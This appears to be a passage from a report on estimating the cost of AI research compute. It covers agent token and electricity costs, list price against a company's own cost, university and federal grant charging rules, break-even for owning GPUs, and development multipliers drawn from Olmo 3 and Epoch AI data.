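All of these figures leave out input tokens, the text that the agents read. GPT-6 Astra's standard price for input is $10 per million tokens, or $1 if the system has recently processed the same text and stored the result. Agents read a lot because each request to the model usually includes the history of the task so far. OpenAI did not publish the number of input tokens, but if its agents read 20 tokens for each one they wrote, the input would have cost between $2.6 million and $26 million. The input could have cost several times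 as much as the output.

One heavy user's public bill suggests that a high ratio is realistic. PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* describes the account of Peter Steinberger, a developer who joined OpenAI. The account used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, an average of 79,000 tokens per request. The $1.3 million bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens, so most of the tokens were probably cheap cached input. Multiplying a total like this by an output price would overstate the bill many times over.

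The Astra rates are also only a stand-in, because the agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable. Willison points out that outsiders don't know what that model costs to run. OpenAI was still training it during the effort and at one point moved the agents to a newer version.

### Could electricity explain the millions?

In the New York Times article *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz wrote that running so many agents for the Navier–Stokes work had probably cost millions of dollars because the chips need enormous amounts of electricity.

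At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in the running example, $1 million buys about 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Using that much in 88 hours takes a steady 136 MW, enough to power about 65,000 GB300 chips by SemiAnalysis' figure of 48,000 per 100 MW. That is more than six chips for each agent. Spending $2 million on electricity in the same time would take about 131,000 chips.

OpenAI may have had that many chips, but they would have cost far more than the power they used. Van Nieuwerburgh's building costs imply $2.28 of capital per available hour for a GB300 chip, so 65,000 chips would cost about $13 million over 88 hours. Each $1 million of electricity would therefore come with about $13 million for machines and buildings. If the power bill alone had run into the millions, meaning at least $2 million, the total would have been at least $28 million, which is hard to reconcile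 with Bubeck's estimate.

Starting from the full cost gives a more plausible result. If the full cost was $3 million and a GB300 costs $2.50 an hour including electricity, the money would pay for 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about 13,600 chips running for 88 hours. Their electricity would cost about $210,000, or 7% of the total. The reported millions could be the electricity alone only if OpenAI's executives left out the cost of the machines, and nothing in the reports suggests they did.

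### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme meant to be secure against quantum computers. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours. Anthropic estimates that it cost about $100,000 and specifies that this is "in API cost". Customers use the API (application programming interface) to send requests to the model from their own programs and pay by the token, so this is the price a customer would pay for the same usage.

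The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. This cost about $100,000 too and took about a billion output tokens, or about $100 per million output tokens, including the cost of the input. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes work would cost $13 million, twice what they would cost at GPT-6 Astra's standard output price.

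Neither of Anthropic's cost figures includes people's time. One researcher worked with the model for a week on HAWK. For AES, Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough about the subject to check the result and write the paper. Cottier and colleagues' study of training costs put the median pay of an AI researcher at $330,000 a year, including benefits and shares. At that rate, 300 hours cost about $50,000, so this work may have raised the cost of the AES result by half. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it.

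### List price against the company's own cost

A customer can use the $100,000 figure for HAWK to estimate what similar work would cost. Anthropic's own cost could have been higher or lower, depending mainly on how many tokens each chip produced.

Suppose the 10,000 GPU-hours in the running example go to inference instead of training. On a busy cluster, those hours still cost $14,900. The table shows what a customer would pay for the output at $50 per million tokens, excluding the charge for input.

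| Output tokens per second from each GPU | Tokens in 10,000 GPU-hours | Customer's price | Company's full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 million | $9,000 | $14,900 |
| 8.3 | 298 million | $14,900 | $14,900 |
| 30 | 1.08 billion | $54,000 | $14,900 |
| 100 | 3.6 billion | $180,000 | $14,900 |

The list price is above the full cost if each chip produces more than about eight tokens a second. This speed depends on the size of the model and on how many requests the chips process together. A company can raise the speed by making requests wait until enough arrive to fill the chips, which may be one reason OpenAI charges half price for batch work. A new model with few users may run on chips that are mostly idle, and then even a high list price can be below the cost of producing the answers. On a cluster that is in use only half the time, each hour of use costs $2.85 instead of $1.49, and the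 break-even speed rises to about 16 tokens a second.

Companies have reasons to set prices well above or below their costs. A high price can help pay for research, staff and free users, while a low price can win customers from a competitor. A company may also accept losses on one product while it waits for the cost of running models to fall. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, expected that offering assistants that run all the time would cost OpenAI money. Customers with large contracts may also pay less than the list price.

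Anthropic's accounts allow a rough guess at HAWK's compute cost. At the second quarter's average of 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, $100,000 of usage corresponds to about $48,000 of compute. The true figure may be lower, because the 48 cents probably also cover research machines, or higher, if Mythos Preview ran less efficiently than the models most customers use.

If the HAWK agents displaced customers who would have paid the list price, the opportunity cost was close to the full $100,000. They probably did, because Anthropic is short of compute. If the agents had run on idle machines, the extra cost would have been only the electricity, perhaps a few thousand dollars.

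Some companies also use dollar figures to describe their own staff's use of AI. Willison reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's use of coding agents reached about $600 a day by late August 2026. The axis is labeled "Daily $ / researcher", which doesn't make clear whether OpenAI valued the tokens at the customer's price or at its own cost. If it used list prices, the chart would overstate what OpenAI spent on agents that ran in quiet hours. The same applies to Steinberger's $1.3 million, which PC Gamer described as a perk of working for OpenAI.

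### The model itself is missing from both figures

The cost of running the agents does not include the cost of training their model. OpenAI had been training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof since 28 August, only days before the agents started. The estimate of several million dollars for the proof almost certainly excludes that training, since solving one problem costs a tiny part of what a company spends on a leading model. Estimating training costs requires other inputs. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, Epoch AI used the cluster size, the run length and a price per GPU-hour.

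Once a model is finished, its training is a sunk cost for the next project, but it is still part of the full cost of the research. The project's share depends on how much other work the model does. Suppose training cost $1 billion and the model produces 200 trillion output tokens before the company replaces it. Training then adds $5 to the cost of each million tokens, so the share for a project that uses 130 billion tokens is $650,000. If the company replaces the model after only 20 trillion tokens, the same project's share is $6.5 million.

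A list price may include part of the cost of training the model, since the company has to recover that cost eventually. Customers can't tell how large that part is, and even the company can't be sure, because it doesn't know how many tokens it will sell before the next model is released. Adding a share of training to a cost based on the list price could therefore count some of the training twice. Adding it to the company's own cost of running the model avoids this, as long as that cost covers only the machines that ran the agents.

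Leaving out the cost of training matters most to another group that wants to repeat the work. If that group can buy access to a similar model, it pays the list price and can ignore the cost of training. But OpenAI had not released the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof when it published the proof, so an outside group would first have needed a comparable model of its own to repeat the run.

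## Costing work on a university cluster or a personal machine

Many researchers pay neither a rental price nor a list price. A graduate student who submits a job to a shared cluster has to wait for it to start, and on a full cluster the job also delays someone else's work. The experiment still looks free because the student gets no bill.

A research grant, the university or a national programme pays for the chips in a university cluster. The university usually provides the room, cooling and electricity from its general budget, and an IT department employs the administrators. Each budget covers only part of the cost, and the researcher who decides to run the experiment may see none of it. A paper that reports only what the team spent can therefore show a compute cost of zero for work that took 10,000 GPU-hours.

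### How a university sets an hourly charge

Some universities charge for time on their clusters. The University of Iowa tells its service centres to calculate their rates once a year by dividing their expected expenses, including salaries, supplies and depreciation, by their expected use. For a cluster, the natural unit of use is the GPU-hour.

Suppose a university owns 64 GPUs at the running example's price of $40,000 per GPU for servers and network. It expects the equipment to last 5.5 years and jobs to use 70% of the available hours, or about 392,000 GPU-hours a year. One administrator costs $150,000 a year.

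| Yearly expense | Amount | Per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation ($2.56 million over 5.5 years) | $465,000 | $1.19 |
| Administrator | $150,000 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $48,500 | $0.12 |
| Total | $664,000 | $1.69 |

The rate already covers idle time, because the university divides its costs by the hours it expects people to use rather than by all the hours in the year. A researcher who pays $1.69 shouldn't divide by utilisation again.

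If jobs take only 50% of the hours, the university collects about $176,000 less than it spends. It can raise the next year's rate or cover the loss itself. The University of Maine's *Service Center Procedure Manual* (2018) calls money that a department gives a facility to help cover its costs an institutional subsidy. A subsidised rate is what the researcher pays, but it understates what the work costs the university.

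Even without a subsidy, the $1.69 is below full cost because it leaves out the building and the cost of finance. Adding them, as in the earlier calculation for owned hardware, brings the cost of this cluster to about $2.45 per GPU-hour used. Each accounts for half of the difference. Universities usually recover the cost of buildings through overhead, a percentage they add to a grant's direct costs.

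### What a US federal grant will pay for

Federal grants fund a large part of American academic research, so universities set their rates to comply with federal accounting rules. The eCFR's *Specialized service facilities* (2 CFR 200.468) covers highly complex or specialised facilities, including computing facilities. A university must charge for them by actual use when the costs are material. Its rates can't favour either its own projects or federal ones, and can recover only the total cost of the service. It must adjust these rates at least every two years to correct for earlier over- or undercharging.

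A university therefore can't charge federal grants $1.69 while letting its other researchers use the cluster for free. It could probably still offer a lower price during quiet hours, as long as that price is available to every user.

Depreciation has a large effect on the hourly rate. Under section 200.436 of the eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), a university must leave out any part of the equipment's cost that the federal government paid when it calculates depreciation. UNC Chapel Hill's *To Depreciate or Not to Depreciate* (2021) explains that the government has already bought the machine, so charging its depreciation to federally funded researchers would bill the government twice.

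The table shows what this does to the charge for the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment on the 64-GPU cluster.

| Who paid for the cluster | Charge for 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| The university bought the machines | $16,900 |
| The university and a federal grant each paid half | $11,000 |
| A federal grant bought the machines | $5,100 |
| A federal grant bought the machines, and the university pays for staff and power | $0 |

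The full cost is about $24,500 in every row. Someone who compares two papers by local charges could conclude that one method costs a third as much as the other when the only difference is who bought the chips.

Age has the same effect. A university can't charge depreciation on equipment past its depreciable life, so this cluster's rate would fall from $1.69 to about 51 cents after 5.5 years, even if the cluster were still fully used.

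Federal rules also presume straight-line depreciation unless clear evidence shows that a machine provides much more of its service early in its life. A university would need such evidence to charge more for new chips and less for old ones, as the value-loss method does. Its rates may include interest on an equipment loan, but not the return the university could have earned on its own money.

A university can charge the government for idle capacity if it reasonably expected to need that capacity and can't reduce it by renting it out or selling it. The government mostly refuses to pay for idle facilities, meaning those that are completely unused and exceed the university's needs, and it can treat widespread idle capacity as an idle facility. A university that buys a cluster far too large for its researchers may therefore have to cover the cost itself.

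These rules could change soon. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rewriting the federal grant rules. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rewrite before 11 December 2026. Until then, the version amended in October 2024 stays in force (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The American Council on Education (2026) found no changes in the proposal to the system of negotiated overhead rates. Anyone preparing a budget after 11 December should check the current text.

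### Full economic costing in the United Kingdom

British universities calculate the full economic cost of a project, which is meant to include academics' time, buildings and administration as well as direct spending. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, usually pays 80% of this cost, and the university has to cover the rest. If a project uses £20,000 of cluster time, UKRI pays £16,000 at that rate.

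The method, the Transparent Approach to Costing, adds a margin for sustainability and investment to what the university spends. It is closer than the American rate to what this report calls full cost, because it allows for replacing equipment as well as paying for existing equipment.

Compute can still look free at a British university, because the university may treat its cluster as part of central services. Research Councils UK, UKRI's predecessor, listed central computing among the indirect costs, which universities charge to each grant according to the number of full-time researchers on it. Two projects with three full-time researchers each would then be charged the same indirect costs, even if one used no GPUs and the other used 100,000 GPU-hours.

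If a university instead charges for the cluster as equipment, each project can pay a share of its yearly cost, including depreciation. The university then deducts the same depreciation from its estates costs, the charge for buildings and premises. If UKRI bought the machine, the estates costs never included that depreciation, so the deduction cancels the charge and the project pays nothing for depreciation.

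The table compares what universities can charge to grants in the two countries. Individual funding programmes may have stricter rules.

| Expense | US federal grant | UKRI grant |
|---|---|---|
| A new server | Yes, with written approval in advance if it costs $10,000 or more | Yes, usually at 80%; items above £25,000 count as equipment |
| Depreciation on a machine the university bought | Yes, until the end of its useful life | Yes, as part of the machine's yearly cost |
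| Depreciation on a machine the funder bought | No | No net charge |
| Electricity | Yes, in the hourly rate or through overhead | Usually through overhead; directly only if use is exceptional and the university records it separately |
| An ordinary computer | Yes, if it is essential to the project | Usually no |

The compute line in a grant application can also be lower than the researchers' own estimate. In a 2026 report, UKRI describes applicants who reduce items that look expensive because they think a lower total will seem more competitive to reviewers. An outsider who prices an experiment from a grant budget may therefore underestimate its cost.

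### How overhead can decide between buying and renting

In the United States, universities charge overhead as a percentage of direct spending, usually including supplies and services but excluding equipment and rental costs. A computer counts as equipment if its price is at least $10,000, or at least the university's own threshold if that is lower. Otherwise, it counts as a supply.

Suppose a researcher has to buy $40,000 worth of computing and the university's overhead rate is 55%.

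| How the researcher spends $40,000 | Overhead | Total charge to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| One server | $0 | $40,000 |
| Five workstations at $8,000 each | $22,000 | $62,000 |
| Cloud time, if the university classes it as a service | $22,000 | $62,000 |
| Cloud time, if the university classes it as rental | $0 | $40,000 |

The definition of the base doesn't mention cloud computing, so the researcher has to ask whether the university classifies it as a service or a rental. If it's a service, buying a server saves the grant $22,000 compared with using the cloud. If it's a rental, using the cloud saves the same amount compared with buying small workstations.

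These differences have little to do with what the computing costs. Overhead pays for things like buildings, power and administration. Cloud time adds $22,000 of overhead to the grant, even though the provider's price already covers a building and power. The server adds none, so the university bears the cost of its room and electricity.

If accounting standards treat a lease as a financed purchase, a grant pays no more for it than it would have paid if the researchers had bought the equipment.

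In Britain, overhead on a grant depends mainly on the number of researchers, so buying a server instead of renting one hardly changes it. But the grant normally pays nothing extra for a server's electricity, while a cloud price includes it, so buying can still look cheaper in the project's budget than it is for the university.

### The University of Chicago's $2.7 million

Some universities value their free compute at what it would have cost to rent. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* reports that the university's data science cluster delivered 810,100 GPU-hours in the year to date, and estimates the "cloud cost avoided" at $2.7 million using public on-demand list rates. That is about $3.33 per GPU-hour.

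The university acknowledges weaknesses in this number. Its scheduler records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so the university multiplies all GPU hours by the average list rate for the chips installed at the time. These were mostly Nvidia A40s in 2023 and mostly the much faster H200s in 2026, so the value it assigns to an hour has risen. The university thinks the figure is probably too low, because researchers compete hardest for the newest cards.

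Other choices push the estimate up. The university points out that anyone renting this much would negotiate a discount, use spot machines or reorganise the work. It also counts all allocated hours, including those when a chip was idle. But it leaves out cloud providers' fees for moving data, which it says dominate real bills for research.

The estimate uses a list rate, which depends on what cloud providers charge, so it differs from both the cluster's marginal cost and its full cost. The marginal cost is mostly electricity, since the university would have saved little else if the researchers had stopped running jobs. The full cost depends on what Chicago paid for its chips, staff and building. The table applies the running example's prices to the same hours. These are not Chicago's own prices, and they leave out the cost of administrators.

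| Price used | Per GPU-hour | 810,100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.12 | $0.1 million |
| Full cost, cluster always in use | $1.49 | $1.2 million |
| Full cost, cluster in use half the time | $2.85 | $2.3 million |
| Chicago's average list rate | $3.33 | $2.7 million |

The saving from owning the cluster is the avoided rent minus the full cost. At these prices, the saving is about $1.5 million if the cluster is always in use and $0.4 million if jobs occupy it half the time. If they occupy it less than about 42% of the time, renting the same hours at list price would have been cheaper.

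Even this assumes that the researchers would have rented every hour, which is unlikely because people run more experiments when they don't have to pay. If they would have rented only 40% of the hours, the university avoided a bill of about $1.1 million, which is less than the full cost in either case. The other 60% still produced research, but that research was probably worth less to the university than the list price of the hours, since nobody would have paid that much for it.

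### A $48,000 server in a basement

One person pays most of the bills for a personal machine, so the costs are easier to check. In *Was my $48K GPU server worth it?*, Rosmine describes leaving a job at a large technology company in 2024 to do independent research, and building a server with six Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs for $48,000. A script logged each GPU's use and power draw every minute.

By 13 March 2026, the server had used about $3,000 of electricity, or $125 a month. Rosmine estimated that renting equivalent machines would have cost $68,000, so owning the server saved $17,000 after the purchase and the power bill. The GPUs had been in use 76% of the time on average, and 85% since the start of 2025. Rosmine had expected more than 95%, with a queue of experiments always waiting, but experiments failed or finished early and the server was down for maintenance three times.

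The monthly electricity figure implies that the account covers about 24 months. Six GPUs in use 76% of that time give about 80,000 GPU-hours, which lets us compare costs per hour.

| Cost basis | Per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.04 | $380 |
| Purchase and electricity, with no resale value | $0.64 | $6,400 |
| Equivalent rental | $0.85 | $8,500 |

These hours aren't comparable with the 10,000 in the running example, because an RTX 6000 Ada is slower than a data-centre chip. Rosmine's server also has slow connections between its GPUs, so it suits many small experiments but not a model split across several chips.

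The $17,000 saving depends heavily on the rental price. Rosmine used on-demand prices, estimated from old web pages because no provider's price history was available. If the same machines had cost 25% less to rent, the bill would have been $51,000, the same as the cost of owning the server. However, Rosmine's way of counting hours favours renting. It assumes that a renter could switch off each GPU separately whenever it sat idle for a full hour, which is difficult if several experiments share a rented server.

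Rosmine doesn't give a resale value. If the server sold for $20,000 after two years, the saving would rise from $17,000 to $37,000, and the cost of ownership would fall to about 39 cents per GPU-hour. The account also leaves out Rosmine's time, which Rosmine says was considerable. At $100 an hour, 170 hours of building and repairs would cancel the $17,000 saving. It doesn't count the cost of the money tied up in the server or the business insurance Rosmine had to buy because the renter's policy would not cover the machine. It also omits rent for the room, since the server ended up in Rosmine's parents' basement.

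Rosmine calculates that the server now saves $90 to $105 a day over renting. This is close to a marginal comparison, because the purchase price no longer matters to the decision to keep the machine. The calculation leaves out the owner's time, the insurance and the fall in resale value. If the server would lose $6,000 in value over the next year, that adds about $16 a day, so keeping it is probably still much cheaper than renting.

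Owning the server also changed how Rosmine chose experiments. When renting, Rosmine had considered whether each run was worth the money, but leaving a GPU idle at home felt like a waste. The number of experiments run on the server is therefore a poor guide to how many would have been worth the rental cost.

### The break-even formula

Owning a machine costs a fixed amount plus electricity for each hour of use, while renting costs the same amount for every hour. The two are equal when:

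*break-even GPU-hours = (purchase price − resale value + other fixed costs) ÷ (rental price per GPU-hour − electricity per GPU-hour)*

Other fixed costs include finance, insurance, space and administrators' time over the period. The rental price should be the expected average for equivalent machines. Dividing the result by the available GPU-hours gives the break-even utilisation. Rosmine's six GPUs had about 105,000 available GPU-hours over two years.

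| Assumptions for Rosmine's server over two years | Break-even GPU-hours | Share of available hours |
|---|---|---|
| No resale value, no other fixed costs | 59,000 | 56% |
| Sold for $20,000 | 34,400 | 33% |
| No resale value, 100 hours of the owner's time at $100 | 71,300 | 68% |
| No resale value, rents 25% lower | 79,900 | 76% |

Rosmine's 76% use was above the break-even point in the first three cases and exactly at it in the last. Someone who used the same server only in the evenings would probably have spent less by renting.

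For a university cluster, the formula's result depends on whose costs are included. In the 64-GPU example, the equipment, building and administrator cost about $914,000 a year, including finance. If the university could rent similar chips for $2.35 an hour each, and only when it needed them, owning would be cheaper above 73% utilisation. If a grant pays for the equipment, the university's own fixed costs fall to about $300,000 a year and its break-even point falls to 24%. At 40% utilisation, owning the cluster then saves the university money, although renting would have cost the university and its funder less in total.

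## Adding failed runs, earlier experiments and borrowed models

A lab can price every hour of a training run at full cost and still miss most of what the research cost, because the run behind a published result is usually the last of many. The earlier runs include small-scale trials, searches for good settings, jobs that crashed and perhaps a full-size model that turned out to be faulty.

The development multiplier measures how much this earlier work adds:

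*development multiplier = development compute ÷ compute of the final training run*

Development compute includes the final run, so the multiplier is never below 1. The 10,000 GPU-hour experiment was the last in a series that took 40,000 GPU-hours, which gives a multiplier of 4. When only the size of the final run is known, multiplying its GPU-hours by the multiplier and the price of a GPU-hour gives an estimate of the whole compute cost.

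### One project, 4,789 jobs

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives an early count of the compute used by a whole project. The count comes from the logs of one of the researchers' own projects, a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days the team ran 4,789 jobs, ranging from a crash after three minutes to a nine-day run. The jobs used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 58 GPUs running around the clock for the whole period.

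| What the figure covers | GPU-hours | Electricity | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 120 | $5 | $52 to $175 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $118 | $1,238 to $4,205 |
| The whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | $9,870 | $103,000 to $350,000 |

The lower rental figures assume a spot price of 43 cents an hour, and the higher ones assume an on-demand price of $1.46. Retraining the model takes 120 GPU-hours. Someone with a new dataset has to search for good settings again, and only a group that repeated the research from the beginning would need all 239,942 GPU-hours. The model's cost can therefore be given as anything from $5 to $350,000.

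Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the hardware for the project would cost $145,000 to buy. If that price is spread evenly over five years, the project's 172 days of use account for about $13,700. Electricity brings the total to about $23,500, less than a quarter of the cheapest rental figure. This assumes that other projects use the machines afterwards.

The project's multiplier is about 2,000. It is that high mainly because the model was small, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of developing a large language model.

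### Estimating the multiplier from job logs

A team can calculate its own multiplier from the scheduler's log, which normally lists each job's owner, number of chips, start and end:

1. Fix the date when the project began, and list everyone who ran jobs for it, including jobs on other clusters and in the cloud.
2. Multiply chips by hours for every job, whether or not it finished.
3. Mark the jobs that produced the released model. If the final run crashed and restarted, every part of it belongs to the final run.
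4. Divide the total by the marked hours.

For the running example, the log might look like this:

| Jobs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pilot runs on small models | 6,000 |
| Search for good settings | 11,000 |
| Jobs that crashed or that the team stopped | 3,000 |
| Full-size run with a fault in the data | 10,000 |
| Final run | 10,000 |
| Total | 40,000 |

If the team left out the faulty full-size run because it contributed nothing to the result, the multiplier would fall from 4 to 3.

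The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which jobs belong to the project can be hard, because jobs often serve two projects and people forget what old jobs were for. Teams can avoid most of this difficulty by labelling each job with a project name when they submit it. Without labels, they can check a sample of jobs with the people who ran them. The sample should include all the longest jobs, since a few of these may account for most of the hours. If the project used several kinds of chip, the team should list the hours for each kind separately, because an hour on an old chip does less work and costs less.

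The team also has to decide what counts as the final run. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mixture of text that a language model trains on, gives unusually complete figures. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, took about 51,000. The multiplier is 1.5 if all the reported experiments count as the final run, and 30 if only one of the largest models counts, at 1,700 GPU-hours. The 1.5 makes more sense here because the paper's result is a comparison that needs all of the reported runs.

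### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Companies rarely publish their logs, but some have disclosed how much they spend on compute for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares these totals with estimates of what the final runs cost.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from documents that the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year that began one quarter later, since companies spend the money some months before a release. They then converted the computation in each final run into dollars:

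*cost = computation ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak speed reached) × price per hour*

They assumed that chips reached 15% to 35% of peak speed in most training and less in reinforcement learning, and that an hour of chip time cost $1.50 to $3.00. They ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws from these ranges to see how far the result could vary. The figures for OpenAI came from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

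| Company and period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

These estimates are uncertain. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu estimate that its final run probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, so the multiplier could be between about 4 and 16. They regard 12.2% as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove its experiments from the research total. Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside suppliers, so its true multiplier may be higher.

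OpenAI's $5 billion is partly an assumption. According to Epoch AI, press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period were three years, the final runs' share would be 8% instead of 9.6%. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the lowest inputs give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high.

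These shares measure dollars, not computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a large final run, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. If final runs take 10% of the money and other research gets half as much computation per dollar, the final runs do 18% of the computation, and the multiplier falls from 10 to 5.5. The multiplier of 10 is the right one for costing research, while 5.5 is the one for estimating how much computation went into a model.

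A multiplier based on spending already includes the idle hours the company paid for, so multiplying the cost of a final run by 8 and then dividing by utilisation would charge for the idle research machines twice.

The OpenAI figure is also old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. It may divide that money quite differently.

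### The full account of Olmo 3

The most detailed public record covers Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the machine time behind the whole family. Training and experiments took 8.34 million H100 hours, of which the final runs took 1.49 million, so the multiplier is 5.6. Morrison and colleagues use "development" for the experiments alone, which took 82.2% of the H100 hours. Dividing development hours by final-run hours would give 4.6, which is one less than the multiplier used here because it leaves the final runs out of the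 total.

The multiplier differs greatly between the stages of training. The model learns from general text in pretraining, then from more carefully chosen data in midtraining. In fine-tuning it learns from examples of good answers, in preference training it learns to favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for answers that pass a check.

| Stage | All H100-hours | Final runs | Multiplier |
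|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,070,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,480,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Preference training | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

Pretraining has the lowest multiplier because its final runs are so large. But it accounts for 41% of experimental hours, so a team that wanted to save money on experiments would look first at pretraining and midtraining.

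Ai2 used another 4.87 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to train on. It ran this work on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer, and each chip counts as two GPUs.

*A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, an article on the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that pretraining used 30.9% of all 13.2 million GPU-hours and synthetic data used 36.9%. It reports that experiments used 82.2% of the GPU-hours that remain when synthetic data is excluded.

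| Work | Share of all 13.2 million GPU-hours | Share of the 8.34 million H100-hours | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 52% | 82% | 68% |
| Synthetic data | 37% | Not included | 17% |

The 30.9% for pretraining includes pretraining experiments. The final pretraining runs alone took just under 10% of the 13.2 million hours. Synthetic data accounts for a much smaller share of the electricity than of the hours, because half an AMD chip drew about 200 watts and an H100 drew about 600.

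Morrison and colleagues put the total at about 12.3 gigawatt-hours. They measured the chips' power use and multiplied it by 2.09 to account for the rest of the servers, the cooling and other losses. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1 million.

The chips would add far more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices an H100 at $2 an hour. At that price, the 8.34 million H100-hours cost $16.7 million, including less than $1 million for electricity. With the running example's capital charge of $1.36 per available hour, the machines and buildings add about $11 million if the cluster is always in use and $23 million if it is in use half the time. The AMD hours add roughly $3 million more if their price is proportional to their power draw.

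Ettinger and colleagues also report that the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on 1,024 chips, at a cost of $2.75 million. They explain that this covers applying a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models. Developing the whole model family cost about six times as much at the same hourly price.

The two papers even differ on which runs count as final and which as experiments. During fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (a setting for how quickly a model changes as it learns) and merged two of the resulting models. The $2.75 million includes all four runs, but Morrison and colleagues count only the two that went into the final model as final runs.

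### Why earlier estimates were lower

The multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 has a median of 2.2. They had little evidence to work with:

- OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of the largest one.
- Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of the largest run.
- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, which implies a multiplier of 2.7.
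- One estimate for Meta's AI systems gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training, or a multiplier of 1.5.

The Olmo 3 record suggests that later figures are higher because development has more stages, each needing its own experiments. For an earlier group of Ai2 models, whose development was mostly pretraining, experiments took about half of the compute, which gives a multiplier of about 2. Olmo 3 added several stages after pretraining.

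Company-wide figures also include basic research and projects that never led to a release, which a single project's log leaves out. If a lab runs ten projects of 40,000 GPU-hours each and three of them produce a result, each successful project's log records 40,000 GPU-hours, but the lab used about 133,000 per result. A growing company also spends money this year on models it will release much later, which raises the multiplier further.

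Morrison and colleagues point out that their 82.2% falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu's study implies for research other than final runs. The agreement is encouraging because one team counted machine hours and the other worked from accounts. Morrison and colleagues also argue that the gap between experiments and final runs would widen if both studies measured computation, because experiments use chips less efficiently. But that inefficiency would narrow the gap, since experiments would account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money.

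An outsider pricing a recent multi-stage language model could reasonably try multipliers of 4 and 10, and use about 2 for an older model that was mostly pretraining. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost was about $40 million for the final run and $90 million for its whole development. Applying OpenAI's 2024 ratio to the final run would give more than $400 million, but that ratio covers a later period and the whole company's research, so it is a poor guide to one model from 2023.

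A multiplier also applies only to the group that did the research. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published work or train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax's lower multiplier fits this idea, but Z.ai's multiplier does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### A $50 model and what it borrowed

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere released s1, a model that reasons through problems before answering. Gizmodo's headline was *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50*. That is right for the final run. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *s1* that it took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour.

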